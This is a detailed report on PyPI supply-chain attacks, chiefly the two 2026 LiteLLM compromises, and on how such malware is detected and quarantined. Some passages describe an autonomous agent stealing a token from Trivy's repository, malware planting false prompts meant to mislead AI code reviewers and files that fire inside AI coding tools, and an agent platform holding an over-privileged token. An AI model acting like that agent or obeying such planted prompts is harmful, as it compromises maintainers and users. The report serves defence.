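| Package | Date | Route | Moment of execution | Time online | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| torchtriton | Dec 2022 | index confusion | import of triton | up to 5 days | unclear; PyTorch heard on 30 Dec |
| "PyToich" and hundreds more | Mar 2024 | look-alike names | installation | about a day and a half for the whole campaign | Mend.io, CERT.at |
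| ultralytics, four versions | Dec 2024 | workflow injection, then an old token | creating a model, then import | over 12 hours | users |
| aliyun-ai-labs-sdk and two others | May 2025 | look-alike names | import, through a model file | under 24 hours | ReversingLabs |
| litellm | Mar 2026 | stolen token | interpreter start or import | 2 h 32 min | users |
| xinference 2.6.0–2.6.2 | Apr 2026 | **unknown** | import | — | users |
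| lightning 2.6.2, 2.6.3 | 30 Apr 2026 | **unconfirmed**, perhaps a leaked token | import | under a day | security companies |
| mistralai 2.4.6, guardrails-ai | May 2026 | workflow injection | — | — | — |
| durabletask 1.4.1–1.4.3 | 19 May 2026 | stolen token or account | import | 1 h 45 min | Amazon's scanner |
| Hades packages | June 2026 | stolen tokens | interpreter start or import | under 30 min for six of them | Endor Labs |
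| mlflow-ui | July 2026 | look-alike name | installation and import | about an hour | — |

It is also unclear how attackers compromised Lightning, a library that organises the training of PyTorch models. Nesbitt attributes the attack to an old token that somehow leaked, and thinks trusted publishing alone would have stopped it. The maintainers' advisory, in OSV's *Compromise of PyTorch Lightning PyPi Package Versions* (2026), still referred to a current investigation when they last updated it on 12 May. There is clearer evidence of how the malicious code was triggered. *PyTorch Lightning 2.6.2 / 2.6.3 Compromised on PyPI* (NewMaxx, 2026) reports that three security companies confirmed on the day of release that the code was in `__init__.py`, which runs on import, and that PyPI blocked installation of the whole project.

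Responsibility for the Xinference attack is also disputed. Satou (2026), in *TeamPCP strikes again*, blamed TeamPCP, a group that had attacked LiteLLM a month earlier. The malicious code contained the comment "hacked by teampcp" and collected much the same secrets as the LiteLLM code. TeamPCP denied involvement and blamed a copycat. Satou also noted that, unlike in the earlier attacks, the Xinference code didn't encrypt what it stole and left nothing behind to keep itself running. The similarities are weak evidence of TeamPCP's involvement, because a copycat could have taken both the comment and the collecting code from the LiteLLM releases, which anyone could study.

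Attribution became harder still in May 2026. Hartman (2026) reports in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* that what seems to be TeamPCP's complete set of attack tools appeared on GitHub, and that others were using modified versions within hours. Similar code in a later attack such as Hades therefore doesn't show that the same people were behind it.

### From impostors to genuine packages

The two attacks before December 2024 used packages that the attackers had created themselves, while most of the 2026 attacks used malicious releases of packages that people already trusted. The table contains selected cases, and dramatic attacks attract more attention, so it can't show how common each route is. But PyPI's staff also noticed a change, and they contrast the LiteLLM attack with most malware on the site, which still arrives as new packages. Nesbitt traces six malicious PyPI uploads to attacks on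 projects' publishing arrangements, and five of them date from March to May 2026.

Attackers have good reason to compromise genuine packages rather than imitate them. An impostor depends on someone making a mistake, while a new release of a genuine package reaches everyone whose software installs the latest version. The fake torchtriton package was downloaded about 2,300 times in a week, and the malicious LiteLLM releases were downloaded over 119,000 times in about two and a half hours. Many downloads come from automated systems, so these figures don't measure the number of victims, but the difference between them is still large enough to be meaningful.

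Impostor packages are still appearing, and they take little effort to make. The fake Airflow login handler and mlflow-ui both appeared in July 2026, a month after `openai-mcp`. According to Scientific Python, a group that advises research software projects, there were 4.5 times as many malicious packages in the first half of 2026 as in all of 2025.

Attackers have also changed when their code runs. The look-alike packages of March 2024 ran it during installation. In every malicious release of a genuine package whose trigger is known, the code ran later, when Python started or when a program imported the package or created a model. Refusing source distributions would therefore not have stopped it.

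Malicious releases now tend to stay up for hours or minutes, whereas torchtriton stayed up for days. Faster removal protects people who wait before upgrading, but it does much less for a build runner that installs the newest version many times an hour.

### How one theft opens the next project

The malware in most of these attacks looked for credentials, and publishing tokens were among the most valuable. PyPI describes a cycle in which attackers steal tokens from developers who install a malicious release, then use them to put malware into the packages those developers maintain. The cycle continues as long as it yields new credentials. Attackers compromised LiteLLM with a token exposed by an earlier attack on Trivy, a security scanner used in LiteLLM's build.

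Some malware can spread to more packages automatically. The Hades code searched for publishing tokens and could use them to upload infected packages to other registries, according to Raj. It also added files to the victim's GitHub repositories that would run the malware when another developer opened the project in certain AI coding tools. The Hacker News reports that Hades could also publish to PyPI through a project's trusted publishing setup.

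Stolen credentials can also lead to attacks far outside Python. Hartman traces one chain from 11 May 2026, when attackers stole credentials in an attack on TanStack, a family of JavaScript packages. A week later they used some of them to publish a malicious version of Nx Console, an extension for the code editor VS Code. It was available for about 18 minutes. In that time a GitHub employee's editor updated itself, and the attackers then copied about 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories. GitHub also named OpenAI and Mistral AI among the victims.

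Months can pass between the steps of a supply-chain attack. Nesbitt traces the theft of secrets from about 23,000 repositories in March 2025 to an access token stolen from a maintainer of the SpotBugs project in November 2024. The token still worked because nobody had replaced it.

Revoking stolen tokens in time prevents attackers from using them to publish malicious code. In September 2025, attackers added workflows to many projects' repositories that sent PyPI tokens to an outside server. PyPI (2025) revoked the affected tokens and found no sign that the attackers had used them on PyPI.

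The cleanup after the durabletask attack was less successful. On 5 June 2026, 17 days after the malicious releases, someone used the same contributor's account to add malware to the project's GitHub repository. Kurmi suggests that either Microsoft had not replaced all of the contributor's credentials, or the malware had infected the contributor's machine again and stolen the new ones.

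## The two LiteLLM compromises of 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source Python project from BerriAI that lets a program call language models from many providers through one interface. Attackers published malicious releases on 24 March and 21 October 2026. In March they stole a publishing token and uploaded two releases directly to PyPI. The LiteLLM team then rebuilt its release process, but in October an attacker took over the new process and used it to build, sign and publish another malicious release.

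### What an attacker gains from LiteLLM

Developers use LiteLLM as a library or as a gateway. The library lets a Python program call more than 100 model services through one interface. The gateway, also called the proxy, is a server between an organisation's programs and the model providers. It stores the providers' keys in a database and tracks what each team spends. PyTorchKR, the Korean PyTorch forum, explains in *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026) that an attacker who breaks into one such server gets the keys to every model account behind it.

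*Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) calls LiteLLM the most popular open-source gateway for language models and reports a scan of roughly 3,000 publicly accessible installations. Nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no login.

LiteLLM also gets installed on machines whose owners never chose it. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) lists DSPy, MLflow, CrewAI, OpenHands and Arize Phoenix, all tools for building AI software, as projects that could install it as a transitive dependency. According to PyPI, LiteLLM is normally installed 15 to 20 million times a week.

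### From Trivy to LiteLLM

The March attack began with Trivy, a security scanner made by Aqua Security that LiteLLM used in its build. According to CloudSEK, a threat intelligence company, the build didn't specify a version of Trivy, so it installed whichever one the system's package manager offered.

SOCRadar traces the Trivy compromise to late February, when an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw exploited a misconfigured workflow in Trivy's GitHub repository and took a privileged access token. Aqua replaced its credentials on 1 March, but not all at once, and the attacker may have seen some of the new ones.

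On 19 March the group TeamPCP used the access that remained to replace the code behind 76 of the 77 version tags of `trivy-action`, which runs Trivy in GitHub workflows, and four minutes later to publish a malicious version of the scanner itself, 0.69.4. A project that requested an older version of `trivy-action` by its tag would get the attackers' code.

The attackers got LiteLLM's publishing token through the malicious scanner, but accounts differ on how they used it. CloudSEK wrote that LiteLLM's own build published the malicious releases, whereas LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) concluded that the attackers had bypassed the build and uploaded the files directly. When The Hacker News (2026) asked about the discrepancy, CloudSEK replied that the accounts described different stages of one attack. That reply settles how the attackers got the token, but not whether the build uploaded the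 files. PyPI's incident report and the official advisory for the two releases describe a stolen token, which fits a direct upload better.

The attackers uploaded version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC on 24 March. They had added their code to `proxy_server.py`, the gateway's main module, so it ran when a program imported that module. Starting the gateway would import it, but a script that used only the library might not.

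Version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later. It had the same code in `proxy_server.py`, plus a startup hook called `litellm_init.pth`, so the malware could run without LiteLLM being imported. Pip only copied the hook into place, and the code ran the next time Python started, although PyPI describes the malware as running "on install".

The malware collected environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials and database passwords, encrypted them, and sent them to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's. Only the attackers had the key to decrypt the data, so even a company that had recorded its network traffic couldn't see what it had lost. According to SOCRadar, on machines connected to Kubernetes, which runs software across groups of servers, the malware also tried to spread to every server in the group. The malware left a background program that regularly checked for further instructions, so uninstalling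 LiteLLM didn't clean the machine.

### How the attackers' mistake revealed the malware

The hook in 1.82.8 launched the credential-stealing code in a new Python process. That process ran the hook again and launched another, and this repeated until the machine ran out of memory. The attackers are very unlikely to have intended this, because the malware's value depended on nobody noticing it.

Callum McMahon found the malicious code in 1.82.8 with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. He published the conversation, and Willison (2026) reproduces part of it, including the line that starts the new Python process and a warning to report the release to PyPI immediately. SOCRadar describes the same symptoms on production systems, where engineers traced crashes to LiteLLM.

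Version 1.82.7 did not have the hook, so it did not create runaway processes. The attackers added the hook to reach more machines, but it probably shortened their undetected access by hours or days.

The attackers also tried to slow the response. Proulx (2026) found that someone used a compromised GitHub account to close the public report about the malware. The same attacker defaced 15 of BerriAI's repositories and made 70 of its private repositories public. The attackers therefore had GitHub access as well as a PyPI token, although revoking the token was the most urgent task.

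### How long the March releases were available

Sources give three different figures for the time between the first upload and PyPI's quarantine, which stops people from installing a project while staff investigate:

| Source | Time available | Quarantine (UTC) |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | about 40 minutes | about 11:19 |
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | about 13:11 |
| Snyk | about three hours | about 13:38 |

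The quarantine times in the first two rows are calculated from the upload at 10:39. The last row comes from Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*. PyPI's figure is the most reliable, because PyPI ran the quarantine and has the records. Its timeline also rules out the 40-minute figure that CloudSEK, SOCRadar and The Hacker News repeat. The first user report reached PyPI 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, so that figure would put the quarantine more than half an hour before the report.

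The difference matters to anyone searching old build logs. LiteLLM advises treating every installation between 10:39 and 16:00 as suspect, which covers the whole period. But the search scripts on the same page cover 08:00 to 12:44 by default, and users must set the date to 24 March themselves. Someone who changes only the date would miss the last 27 minutes before the quarantine.

The 119,000 downloads of the two releases averaged about 780 a minute, compared with LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 installations a minute. From this, PyPI concluded that 40 to 50 percent of installations didn't pin a version and so fetched the newest one.

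Some common ways of running LiteLLM were safe. The official container image, which packages the gateway with everything it needs, used fixed versions of its dependencies, so it never fetched the malicious releases. Customers of the hosted service, LiteLLM Cloud, and people who installed from the source code on GitHub also avoided them.

### What the 434,000 files and 2,500 organisations count

In August CloudSEK published a list of more than 2,500 organisations that the attack might have exposed, and put the number of exposed build pipelines at 434,000. The list came from files stolen by the attackers, which CloudSEK had obtained through confidential sources.

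CloudSEK told The Hacker News that the larger number counts captured files and transfers of stolen data, not pipelines. Each file corresponds to roughly one run of a build job, and a busy project runs the same job repeatedly. The telecommunications company Orange, for example, has 5,642 runs in the data.

The 2,500 organisations are those that CloudSEK could match to the files, mainly by build machine names and code contributors' email domains. A "high confidence" match means that the file very probably came from that organisation's systems, but not that it contained credentials or that the attackers used any. Volkswagen, for example, has a high-confidence entry with 2,242 runs and no secrets.

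Most of these organisations weren't first exposed through LiteLLM. The data cover Trivy, LiteLLM and KICS, a Checkmarx scanner that TeamPCP also compromised. SOCRadar examined records for 2,188 organisations and found that 2,085 (95 percent) had lost data before 24 March. No malicious LiteLLM release existed before that date. The earliest record dates from 18 minutes after the attackers published the malicious version of Trivy.

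That leaves 103 organisations that first appear on 24 March, but this isn't a count of LiteLLM's victims either. An organisation that had already lost data through Trivy could also have installed LiteLLM. The matching relied on details from build machines, so it would probably have missed a developer's laptop. CloudSEK's list can help a company decide whether to investigate, but it is a poor measure of how much damage LiteLLM caused.

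### Confirmed victims of the March campaign

Mercor, a company that recruits experts to help train AI models, said the malicious LiteLLM versions had affected it and that it had contained the unauthorised activity, according to The Hacker News.

Other confirmed victims lost their credentials through Trivy. Checkmarx said attackers used credentials from the Trivy attack to enter its GitHub repositories and publish malicious software. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for the EU's institutions, concluded with high confidence that the Trivy attack had compromised an Amazon cloud account belonging to the European Commission. The attackers took about 91.7 gigabytes of compressed data.

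On 27 March, three days after the LiteLLM releases, malicious versions of telnyx, a Python library for telephone services, appeared on PyPI. Datadog Security Labs attributes them to the same campaign and advises anyone who installed either package to assume that the attackers took every credential on the machine.

In July the FBI warned that criminals linked to the group would probably use the stolen credentials long after the theft. SOCRadar later saw a broker on Telegram offering more than 150 gigabytes of data from the campaign. A company that removed LiteLLM in March but kept its old cloud keys could still be at risk.

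### What LiteLLM changed after March

BerriAI stopped all LiteLLM releases, replaced its maintainers' credentials and hired Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, to investigate. The team compared earlier releases on PyPI with their source code on GitHub and found them clean. BerriAI reported that the security company Veria Labs had independently reviewed the last 20 versions.

LiteLLM resumed releases on 30 March with version 1.83.0, using a new build system called CI/CD v2. It intended the system to limit what each package can access, keep fewer secrets in environment variables, avoid compromised packages and prevent tampering with releases. The team moved publishing into a separate repository and adopted trusted publishing. It also began signing its container images with cosign, a tool that lets users check who signed an image.

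Veria Labs later audited the gateway, and BerriAI started paying for reports of serious flaws, including supply-chain weaknesses and ways to get into the gateway without logging in.

The new system would have made the March attack much harder. The attack relied on the malicious Trivy stealing a secret that could be used later, and a build with trusted publishing doesn't hold one. Separate build environments also make a scanner less likely to run beside the publishing job. The remaining risk was that someone could gain control of the release system itself.

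### The October attack

The LiteLLM team published its root-cause report two days after the October release. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, describes how it happened:

1. On 27 May a configuration file in a public GitHub repository exposed the master key to the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental system the team used to run coding agents. The team noticed quickly, removed the file and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but never revoked the master key.
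2. On 10 October, 136 days later, the attacker used the key to enter the platform. The agents there needed a GitHub token to propose code changes. The team had given them one from the account of the organisation's owner, with all the owner's rights.
3. With the owner's token, the attacker added workflows to internal repositories that sent out any secrets the builds could access. This produced two more tokens, both belonging to engineers with maintainer rights.
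4. The attacker tried to change the release repository so that it would build LiteLLM from a malicious copy of the source. The repository's strict approval rules blocked the change. The attacker then used the owner's token to disable the rules and pushed the change anyway.
5. A release normally needed the approval of a special account that worked only from a physical device in the office. That week the team had relaxed the rule, so that any two engineers could trigger and approve a release, because it wanted to publish fixes more often. The attacker started the release with one engineer's token and approved it with another's.
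6. The official pipeline built version 1.107.0, signed it and published it.

Two-factor authentication didn't help. GitHub issues this type of token after the user logs in with both factors and doesn't ask for them again when someone uses the token to make a sensitive change.

PyTorchKR reported that the LiteLLM team initially believed the attacker had found a developer's token in the logs of an internal LiteLLM server. LiteLLM later warned that some of its early updates were wrong or incomplete and referred readers to Wang's report, which traces the token to the agent platform.

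### The release and its effects

The malicious version appeared on PyPI at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October and stayed available for about 1 hour and 43 minutes. The team learned of it shortly before 13:00, and PyPI stopped serving it at 13:23.

The container images stayed up longer, from 11:46 to 14:20, because the team had to wake the people who could access the image registry. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists the affected tags on Docker Hub and GitHub's registry as `v1.107.0`, `latest`, `main-latest` and `main-stable`. The official image had been the safe choice in March, but this time an administrator could have received the malware by downloading the usual image again, because the last three are general tags that the team moves from release to release.

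The malicious code in the October release, 1.107.0, ran whenever Python started, as it had in 1.82.8. In *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, Singh (2026) found a `.pth` file that stole credentials and a `sitecustomize.py` file that gave the attacker continued access. A search for `.pth` files alone would have missed `sitecustomize.py`. Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026) also describe theft through startup hooks in *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*.

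The malware took the same broad range of secrets as in March. Cornelißen reports that it also took passwords saved in browsers, tokens for AI coding tools and the model-provider keys stored in the gateway's database. PyTorchKR advised victims to delete the malicious files before using pip to install the clean version 1.106.2, because starting pip would run the hooks again.

The security company Wiz estimated that there were about 49,000 downloads (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. Replacing the credentials the next day would have been too late to prevent this.

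### Comparing the two attacks control by control

Both attacks depended on a credential its owner knew had been exposed. Aqua had not fully replaced the Trivy credentials, and BerriAI had overlooked its master key. The attacks then proceeded very differently, so most of the other controls mattered in only one of them.

| Control | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Fully revoking exposed credentials | would have stopped TeamPCP's takeover of Trivy | would have kept the attacker out of the agent platform |
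| Fixing Trivy to a checked version | would probably have kept the malicious scanner out of the build | irrelevant |
| Trusted publishing | would have left no stored PyPI token to steal | in use, but the release came from the trusted workflow |
| Approval rules on the release repository | a direct upload avoided them | worked until the attacker disabled them with the owner's token |
| Release approval from the office device | a direct upload would have avoided it | relaxed that week |
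| Limited rights for the agents' token | irrelevant | would have prevented the attacker from disabling the rules |
| Signed container images | the official images were clean | the pipeline signed the malicious images |

The relaxed approval rule is the most striking mistake, but it probably wasn't decisive. Wang points out that an attacker with the owner's token could have relaxed or removed the rule themselves. Wang thinks the attacker used separate engineers' tokens so the activity would look normal in the logs. Keeping the rule would have forced the attacker to make another conspicuous change, which might have warned the team earlier.

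In its first incident report, the team said the attacker had to defeat "multiple independent security controls". The root-cause report suggests the controls weren't very independent, since one token was enough to undermine all of them. The owner's account could change both the repository's rules and the release approvals, and signing happened automatically at the end of the pipeline.

Revoking the master key would have been the simplest way to prevent the October attack. Giving the agents a separate account that could only propose changes would have limited the damage if someone else had got into the platform. The attacker tried to get a malicious change approved in the normal way and failed, so the repository's rules stopped everyone except an owner.

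The March improvements were meant to protect the publishing step against someone who had stolen an upload token, which was a reasonable purpose. The October attacker had the rights of the person who controlled that step, and so could use the protected pipeline instead of going around it. The October compromise therefore doesn't show that the improvements were useless.

### LiteLLM's commitments after October

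During the October investigation, the team removed every member from its GitHub organisation except one account it was confident the attacker hadn't reached. It also began revoking all the tokens for its internal systems and suppliers, including those it had no evidence the attacker had taken. In May, by contrast, the team had tried to revoke only the keys it knew it had exposed.

In November, after the root-cause report, LiteLLM published *What we are changing after October 21*, which explains why the March improvements failed to prevent the second attack and what the team committed to change. Since 15 November, starting with version 1.111.0-dev.3, the team has signed releases without a stored signing key. Cosign instead ties each signature to the identity of the workflow that produced the release. Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026) reproduces the December instructions for checking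 that an image came from the `release.yml` workflow on the main branch of the `project-releaser` repository.

This removes another secret that an attacker could steal, and the check would detect an image signed outside the official release process. But a malicious image could still pass if an attacker did what the October attacker did, changing the release repository and then running the official release process. The protection depends on who can change `project-releaser` and whether an owner can override its rules.

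The team also changed how it distributes security fixes. LiteLLM (2026) announced a private package registry on 27 October, arguing that attackers with AI agents can quickly turn a public fix into an exploit. The registry is now running, and its users get fixes for the most severe vulnerabilities first. Everyone else gets them when the team publishes the details. This gives registry users time to upgrade but leaves others with a vulnerable version for longer. The team has promised that all fixes will still become public.

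Trail of Bits has since finished reviewing LiteLLM's code under Patch the Planet, a programme it runs with OpenAI to improve the security of open-source projects. LiteLLM said it would release the resulting fixes over three to four weeks, with fixes for the most severe flaws going to the private registry first. The review and the registry should make it harder to break into a running gateway. Neither would have stopped the attacks of March and October, because the attackers didn't need a flaw in LiteLLM's code.

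## Detecting malicious packages before and after they run

Users noticed the March LiteLLM malware because a mistake in it made their machines run out of memory. Most attackers don't make that mistake, so defenders have to look for malicious code themselves. They can examine a package before anyone uses it and watch what Python does on the machines that run the package.

### What a vulnerability scanner looks for

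Many companies already run a vulnerability scanner on their Python projects. The scanner takes package names and versions from a lock file or a list of installed packages and looks them up in a database of known problems, such as OSV. It doesn't read the packages' code, so it doesn't flag a malicious release in its first hours, when the database has no record of it. Real Python therefore recommends scanning for known vulnerable versions and waiting before installing new releases, in case they are malicious.

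OSV-Scanner, a free tool, can flag a malicious package once someone has published a record of it. Among other sources, it checks a collection of malicious-package records kept by OpenSSF, a foundation that works on open-source security. In OpenSSF's demonstration, it marked LiteLLM as malicious under the record MAL-2026-2144.

The most common GitHub setup for OSV-Scanner scans each proposed change and reports only the malware that the change would introduce. If the package's malware record appears a day after the team merges the change, that check won't report it, so the team also needs to scan all its dependencies regularly. The regular scan covers only what is installed now. If a build runner installed the malicious version last week and has since moved to a clean one, only the old build logs will show it.

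### Static rules

A static scanner searches a package's files for suspicious patterns without running the code. For example, GuardDog, an open-source tool from the monitoring company Datadog, has rules for detecting code that decodes and executes hidden text or replaces the normal install command. It also checks the package's description and whether its name imitates that of a popular package.

Static rules are fast and point the reviewer to a particular line. They can find malicious code whenever it is meant to run, as long as the scanner reads every file. *One Detector Fits All* (Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues, 2025) examines 92 malicious releases that its own detector caught on PyPI in spring 2025. The malicious code was in the install script, `setup.py`, in 35 releases, in `__init__.py` in 19 and in some other file in 38, so a scanner that read only the install script would have missed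 more than 60 percent of them.

The main weakness of static rules is that legitimate packages do many of the same things as malware. A cloud library has to read credentials and open network connections, and a build tool has to start other programs. Rules written for Python source also don't work on the machine code in an extension module, where Raj found the trigger in one group of Hades packages.

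### Running the package in a sandbox

A sandbox is an isolated machine or container in which a tool runs a package and records what it does. OpenSSF's open-source Package Analysis installs and imports packages in a sandbox and records which files they open, which commands they run and which addresses they contact. Disguising the code helps an attacker less against a sandbox, because a program that steals an SSH key has to open the key file however its source code looks.

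A sandbox records only what happens during the test, so one that stopped after importing the package would have missed the first Ultralytics miner. OSCAR, a research tool, also calls the package's functions and classes with generated inputs. Montaruli and colleagues consider OSCAR too complex to check every PyPI release as it arrives.

Some malware also depends on what else is installed. The Hacker News' *8 Malicious PyPI Packages Use Python Dependencies as Keys* (2026) describes a campaign that the security company Island traced back to 25 September 2026. The attackers published eight packages in four waves. The latest wave, in December, consisted of `mailreader`, which contained a working email parser and the encrypted malicious data, and `confext`, which came from a different PyPI account and contained the code that loaded the data. The data could be decrypted only if the Python process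 had already loaded part of one very common package. The malware then installed a startup hook that remained after the user uninstalled the packages.

A scanner checking either package alone would have found little wrong with it, and `mailreader` would have behaved normally in a sandbox that imported only that package. PyPI can't test every combination, because its more than 400,000 packages (*Cutting the Gordian Knot*, 2026) form about 80 billion possible pairs. But a company has only one set of locked dependencies for each project. It can install that set in a sandbox without real keys and run the project's tests there, which would load the packages together as the real program does.

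### Comparing a release with its source

Reviewers can also compare the published archive with the project's source repository or with the previous release. The free tool diffoscope unpacks two archives and lists the differences file by file. The comparison works well when an attacker adds code after the source review, as in the malicious durabletask releases, because the reviewer has to read only a few changed lines.

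This comparison shows where a package changed, but someone still has to work out what the change does. When an analyst at CERT.at (2025) used it on `aiohappyeyeball`, an imitation of a networking package that many AI libraries install indirectly, it quickly exposed the added lines. The package also contained a file of unreadable binary data, and the analyst took much longer to work out how the lines used it, at one point asking others for help.

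Legitimate releases also differ from their repositories, since wheels often contain generated files and compiled libraries. A compiled library may change with every release, so a reviewer learns little from a difference there. A newly invented package may have nothing to compare it with. If the attacker has put the same malicious code in the repository, the archive and the source will match.

### Review by language models

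A language model can read unfamiliar code and explain what it appears to do, even if no detection rule covers it. Claude Code helped a user examine the March LiteLLM release this way. But that user already suspected something was wrong, and examining one suspicious release is easier than checking thousands that are nearly all harmless.

The Cerebro system checked packages for malicious code using a language model trained on sequences of actions taken from packages' code. According to Montaruli and colleagues, it ran on PyPI for seven months, and 18.2 percent of its alarms were genuine. Today's models are far more capable than Cerebro's, so that figure is weak evidence of how well they would do.

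A model can judge only the code it receives, so one that reviewed `mailreader` without `confext` would have had half the evidence. Attackers have also begun trying to mislead AI reviewers with false prompts, such as the one that opened the main script in the June 2026 Hades packages. *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports Amazon's view that attackers are starting to probe AI-based code systems and that generative AI is changing what malicious packages look like. A model that reviews packages should therefore have no credentials and no way to run the code, and its approval shouldn't replace other checks.

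### Tests on newer packages

Detectors tend to do well on malware that resembles their training data, so tests on later packages are more informative. Montaruli and colleagues trained several models on MalwareBench, a collection of 3,190 malicious and 3,368 benign Python packages from autumn 2023. The models count features of the code, such as network calls and encoded strings. With false alarms limited to 1 percent of benign packages, the best model caught 95 percent of the malicious packages held out of its training.

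GuardDog caught 6.6 percent of the malware at the same limit on false alarms. This figure understates its usefulness, because a user who accepts more false alarms will catch more malware. The trained models also had the advantage of learning from the same collection.

The researchers then tested their model on 122,398 releases that appeared on PyPI between October and December 2024, again limiting the false-positive rate to 1 percent. It caught 246 malicious releases, 69 percent of the total, and wrongly flagged 1,210 others. They then retrained the model with these releases added to the training data. On 91,949 releases from 31 March to 6 May 2025, the retrained model caught 83 percent of the malicious ones, compared with 71 percent without the newer data.

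Lowering the limit reduces the false alarms but also lets more malware through, as the results for the 2025 releases show:

| False-alarm limit | Malicious releases caught (of 216) | False alarms | False alarms per genuine detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 196 | 9,152 | 47 |
| 1% | 180 | 781 | 4.3 |
| 0.1% | 92 | 81 | 0.9 |
| 0.05% | 77 | 35 | 0.5 |

The real detection rates could be lower. Montaruli and colleagues used public databases and checked their detectors' alarms to identify malicious releases, so they would have counted unnoticed malware as benign.

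A company can use a more sensitive setting than PyPI because it has fewer packages to check. The same study followed a large software company's 584 Python dependencies for 37 days, during which they had 1,596 releases. At the 10 percent setting, the detector raised 46 false alarms, just over one a day. That is 2.9 percent of the releases, which suggests that established packages look less suspicious than the average upload. None of the dependencies came under attack in that time, so the trial can't show how many attacks the detector would have caught.

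### False alarms at PyPI's scale

Malicious packages, like malicious model files, are so rare that even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. According to PyPI (2025), publishers uploaded more than 3.9 million files that year, or about 10,700 a day. Security Boulevard's *Open Source Malware Instances Increased 73% in 2025* (2026) gives ReversingLabs' count of 891 malicious PyPI packages for the same year, about 2.4 a day. Suppose a detector examines every file, wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the harmless ones and catches 43 percent of the malicious packages, as the model of Montaruli and colleagues did at that setting:

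- False alarms: 10,700 × 0.001 ≈ 10.7 a day
- Genuine detections: 2.4 × 0.43 ≈ 1.0 a day

The reviewer would see about ten false alarms for every malicious package the detector caught. If the detector wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless packages and caught 83 percent of malicious ones, the reviewer would see about 53 false alarms for each one caught.

The number of malicious packages is uncertain, and a higher number would mean fewer false alarms per genuine detection. Larson (2026), in *PSF Security Engineer Update (PyCon US 2026)*, counted more than 2,800 malware reports since the previous year's conference. If each report concerned a different malicious package, the 0.1 percent detector would still raise about three false alarms per genuine detection. But several people often report the same package, and PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM alone.

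The table shows a better ratio, slightly under one, partly because Montaruli and colleagues counted releases. A release can include dozens of wheels for different systems, and a reviewer could handle all their alarms together. Their sample also contained 5.8 malicious releases a day, more than twice ReversingLabs' average. The ratio of ten to one is therefore somewhat pessimistic for a detector that groups files well.

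Both totals have risen since. Slashdot's *Python's CVEs Triple. Anthropic Funds a New Security Developer* (2026) quotes Larson as saying that the amount of malware published on and removed from PyPI rose 60 percent in a year. That is a much smaller increase than Scientific Python's figure for the first half of 2026, so the two figures probably count different things.

PyPI's maintainers could spare only about 20 minutes a week for malware alarms, at roughly one minute each, according to interviews that Montaruli and colleagues cite. At that rate, eleven false alarms a day would take about 75 minutes a week. PyPI started its own malware-scanning trial in 2020 and abandoned it two years later because of false positives. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* reports that existing PyPI detectors have false-positive rates of 15 to 30 percent and produce over 4,000 false alerts a week. It warns that so many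 false alerts lead organisations to switch off their security tools.

### Reports and quarantine

PyPI now relies mainly on outsiders to find malware. Security companies scan new releases with their own tools and report what they have checked. PyPI's *Malware Reporting Evolved* (2024) describes a change that also lets any logged-in user click "Report project as malware" on a project's page. Trusted researchers can send reports automatically. Between March and August 2024, PyPI received 498 reports through the button and 403 through the automatic channel (PyPI, 2024).

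PyPI administrators who believed a malware report once had only one real option, deleting the project, which is almost impossible to undo. PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) describes a milder step, in use since August 2024. A quarantined project disappears from the index that installers read, and its owner can't change it, but an administrator can restore it. In the first months, administrators quarantined about 140 projects. They restored one, whose owner had broken the rules by including obfuscated code and then corrected it, and removed the rest.

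Quarantine applies to the whole project, including its clean older versions. PyPI's developers chose this because most malware arrives as a new project with a single release. When attackers compromise an established package, even a build that uses a safe old version will fail if it has to download that version from PyPI. Since August 2025, PyPI has also marked these projects as quarantined (PyPI, 2025). A company that keeps its own copy of PyPI packages can use the mark to stop distributing quarantined packages.

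PyPI has also begun to quarantine projects automatically. The 2024 plan was to act when two trusted researchers reported a project, or one trusted researcher and one ordinary user. In March 2026, reports from trusted researchers triggered the quarantine of telnyx without an administrator. It took longer than the quarantine of LiteLLM three days earlier, as PyPI's records show:

| Package | Upload to first report | First report to quarantine | Total |
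|---|---|---|---|
| litellm | 1 h 19 min | 1 h 12 min | 2 h 32 min |
| telnyx | 1 h 45 min | 1 h 57 min | 3 h 42 min |

Automation removes the wait for an administrator, but the system still has to wait for enough credible reports. Automation should help most at night and at weekends, when administrators are less likely to be available.

PyPI handled 66 percent of the 2025 malware reports within four hours and 92 percent within 24 hours. The slowest took four days. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook points out that response time matters only after someone has detected the malware. For both LiteLLM and telnyx, roughly half the exposure period had passed before the first report.

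The Python Software Foundation, which runs PyPI, hired another security developer in autumn 2026 with a grant from Anthropic. According to Slashdot, the hire should free up time to expand automatic quarantine.

### Signs on the machine

If a malicious release gets past these checks, its behaviour may still reveal it. The security company Aikido published the code that the attacker added to durabletask in May 2026. On Linux, importing the package downloaded a program to the temporary directory and started it as a separate Python process, which kept running after the original program ended. The code hid all errors and output from the developer. Monitoring software could have detected the connection to an unfamiliar web address, the new program in the temporary directory and the unexpected child process.

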